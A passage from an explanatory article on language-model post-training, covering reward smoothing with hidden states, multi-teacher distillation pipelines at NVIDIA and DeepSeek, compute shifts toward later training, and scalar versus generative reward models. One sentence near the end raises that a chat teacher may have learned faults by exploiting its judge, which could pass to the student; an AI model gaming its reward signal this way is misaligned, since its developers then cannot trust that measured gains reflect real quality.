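where $I$ is the identity matrix, $L$ is a matrix built from the similarities between responses, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the smoothing. For two responses with scores of 1.0 and 0.4, a similarity of 0.5 and $\lambda=1$, the gap halves and the scores become 0.85 and 0.55.

With Skywork-Reward-V2 and GRPO, Li and colleagues' method raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 36.3% to 42.9%. Assigning the hidden states to the wrong responses made results worse than plain GRPO, so the gain came from the information in those states and not from smoothing alone. The method adds almost no computation because the network already produces the hidden states, and each response still gets a single reward.

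### Preference training among the other stages

InstructGPT's three stages ended with reinforcement learning against a reward model. In 2026, preference training is one part of a much longer process. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) describes a common recipe in which developers start with supervised fine-tuning, train separate specialist models for different subjects, and then distill the specialists into one final model. He traces the distillation step to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and lists DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among those that use it.

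Reinforcement learning as a whole has grown substantially. Lambert cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that, between early 2024 and late 2026, the share of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute spent on pre-training fell from 67% to 7%, while the share for later training rose from 5% to 55%. These figures do not separate preference training from other later training, but much of the new work trains agents in environments that can check the results.

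Nano's pipeline starts with supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiers, preference training against the generative judge, and a second round of reinforcement learning with verifiers. In Amazon's Rufus-Air, training with the learned reward for open-ended responses comes last.

Ultra's pipeline is more complex. After supervised fine-tuning and a broad reinforcement learning stage, NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist teachers for subjects such as software engineering, search and office work. The chat teacher learned from the generative judge over several rounds. The teacher for instruction following and factual accuracy also got some preference training, which kept it from becoming too narrow.

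In distillation, the final model, called the student, writes its own responses, and the teacher for that subject assesses every token. The training signal for a token $y_t$ is

$$\log \pi_T(y_t\mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $s_t$ is the text so far. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the signal is +0.69 and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1, the signal is −1.10. The student thus gets feedback on every token, while the chat teacher itself learned from one number per response.

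DeepSeek also distils more than ten teachers into one student, but it compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, because using only the sampled token made training unstable. In early tests, NVIDIA found no benefit from comparing full distributions. Both companies' formulas give each subject a weight. A combined reward used to set the balance between goals, which now depends partly on these weights and on the mix of prompts.

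After two rounds of distillation, NVIDIA found that the student had closed 72% of the gap with its teacher on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, but only 17% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. NVIDIA's results include no open-ended preference test such as Arena-Hard, so it is unclear how much of the chat teacher's training reached the final model. Distillation could pass on faults that the chat teacher learned by exploiting the judge, as well as its strengths.

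Scalar reward models are still in use. Amazon used one for Rufus-Air, though it did not train its own. Researchers still train new ones, including WildReward and the model that Alibaba's team uses to grade critiques. DeepSeek and NVIDIA use generative judges for the work that scalar models once did. The largest closed developers seldom describe their reward models in detail, so published reports show a shift at particular companies but not how many companies still train scalar models.
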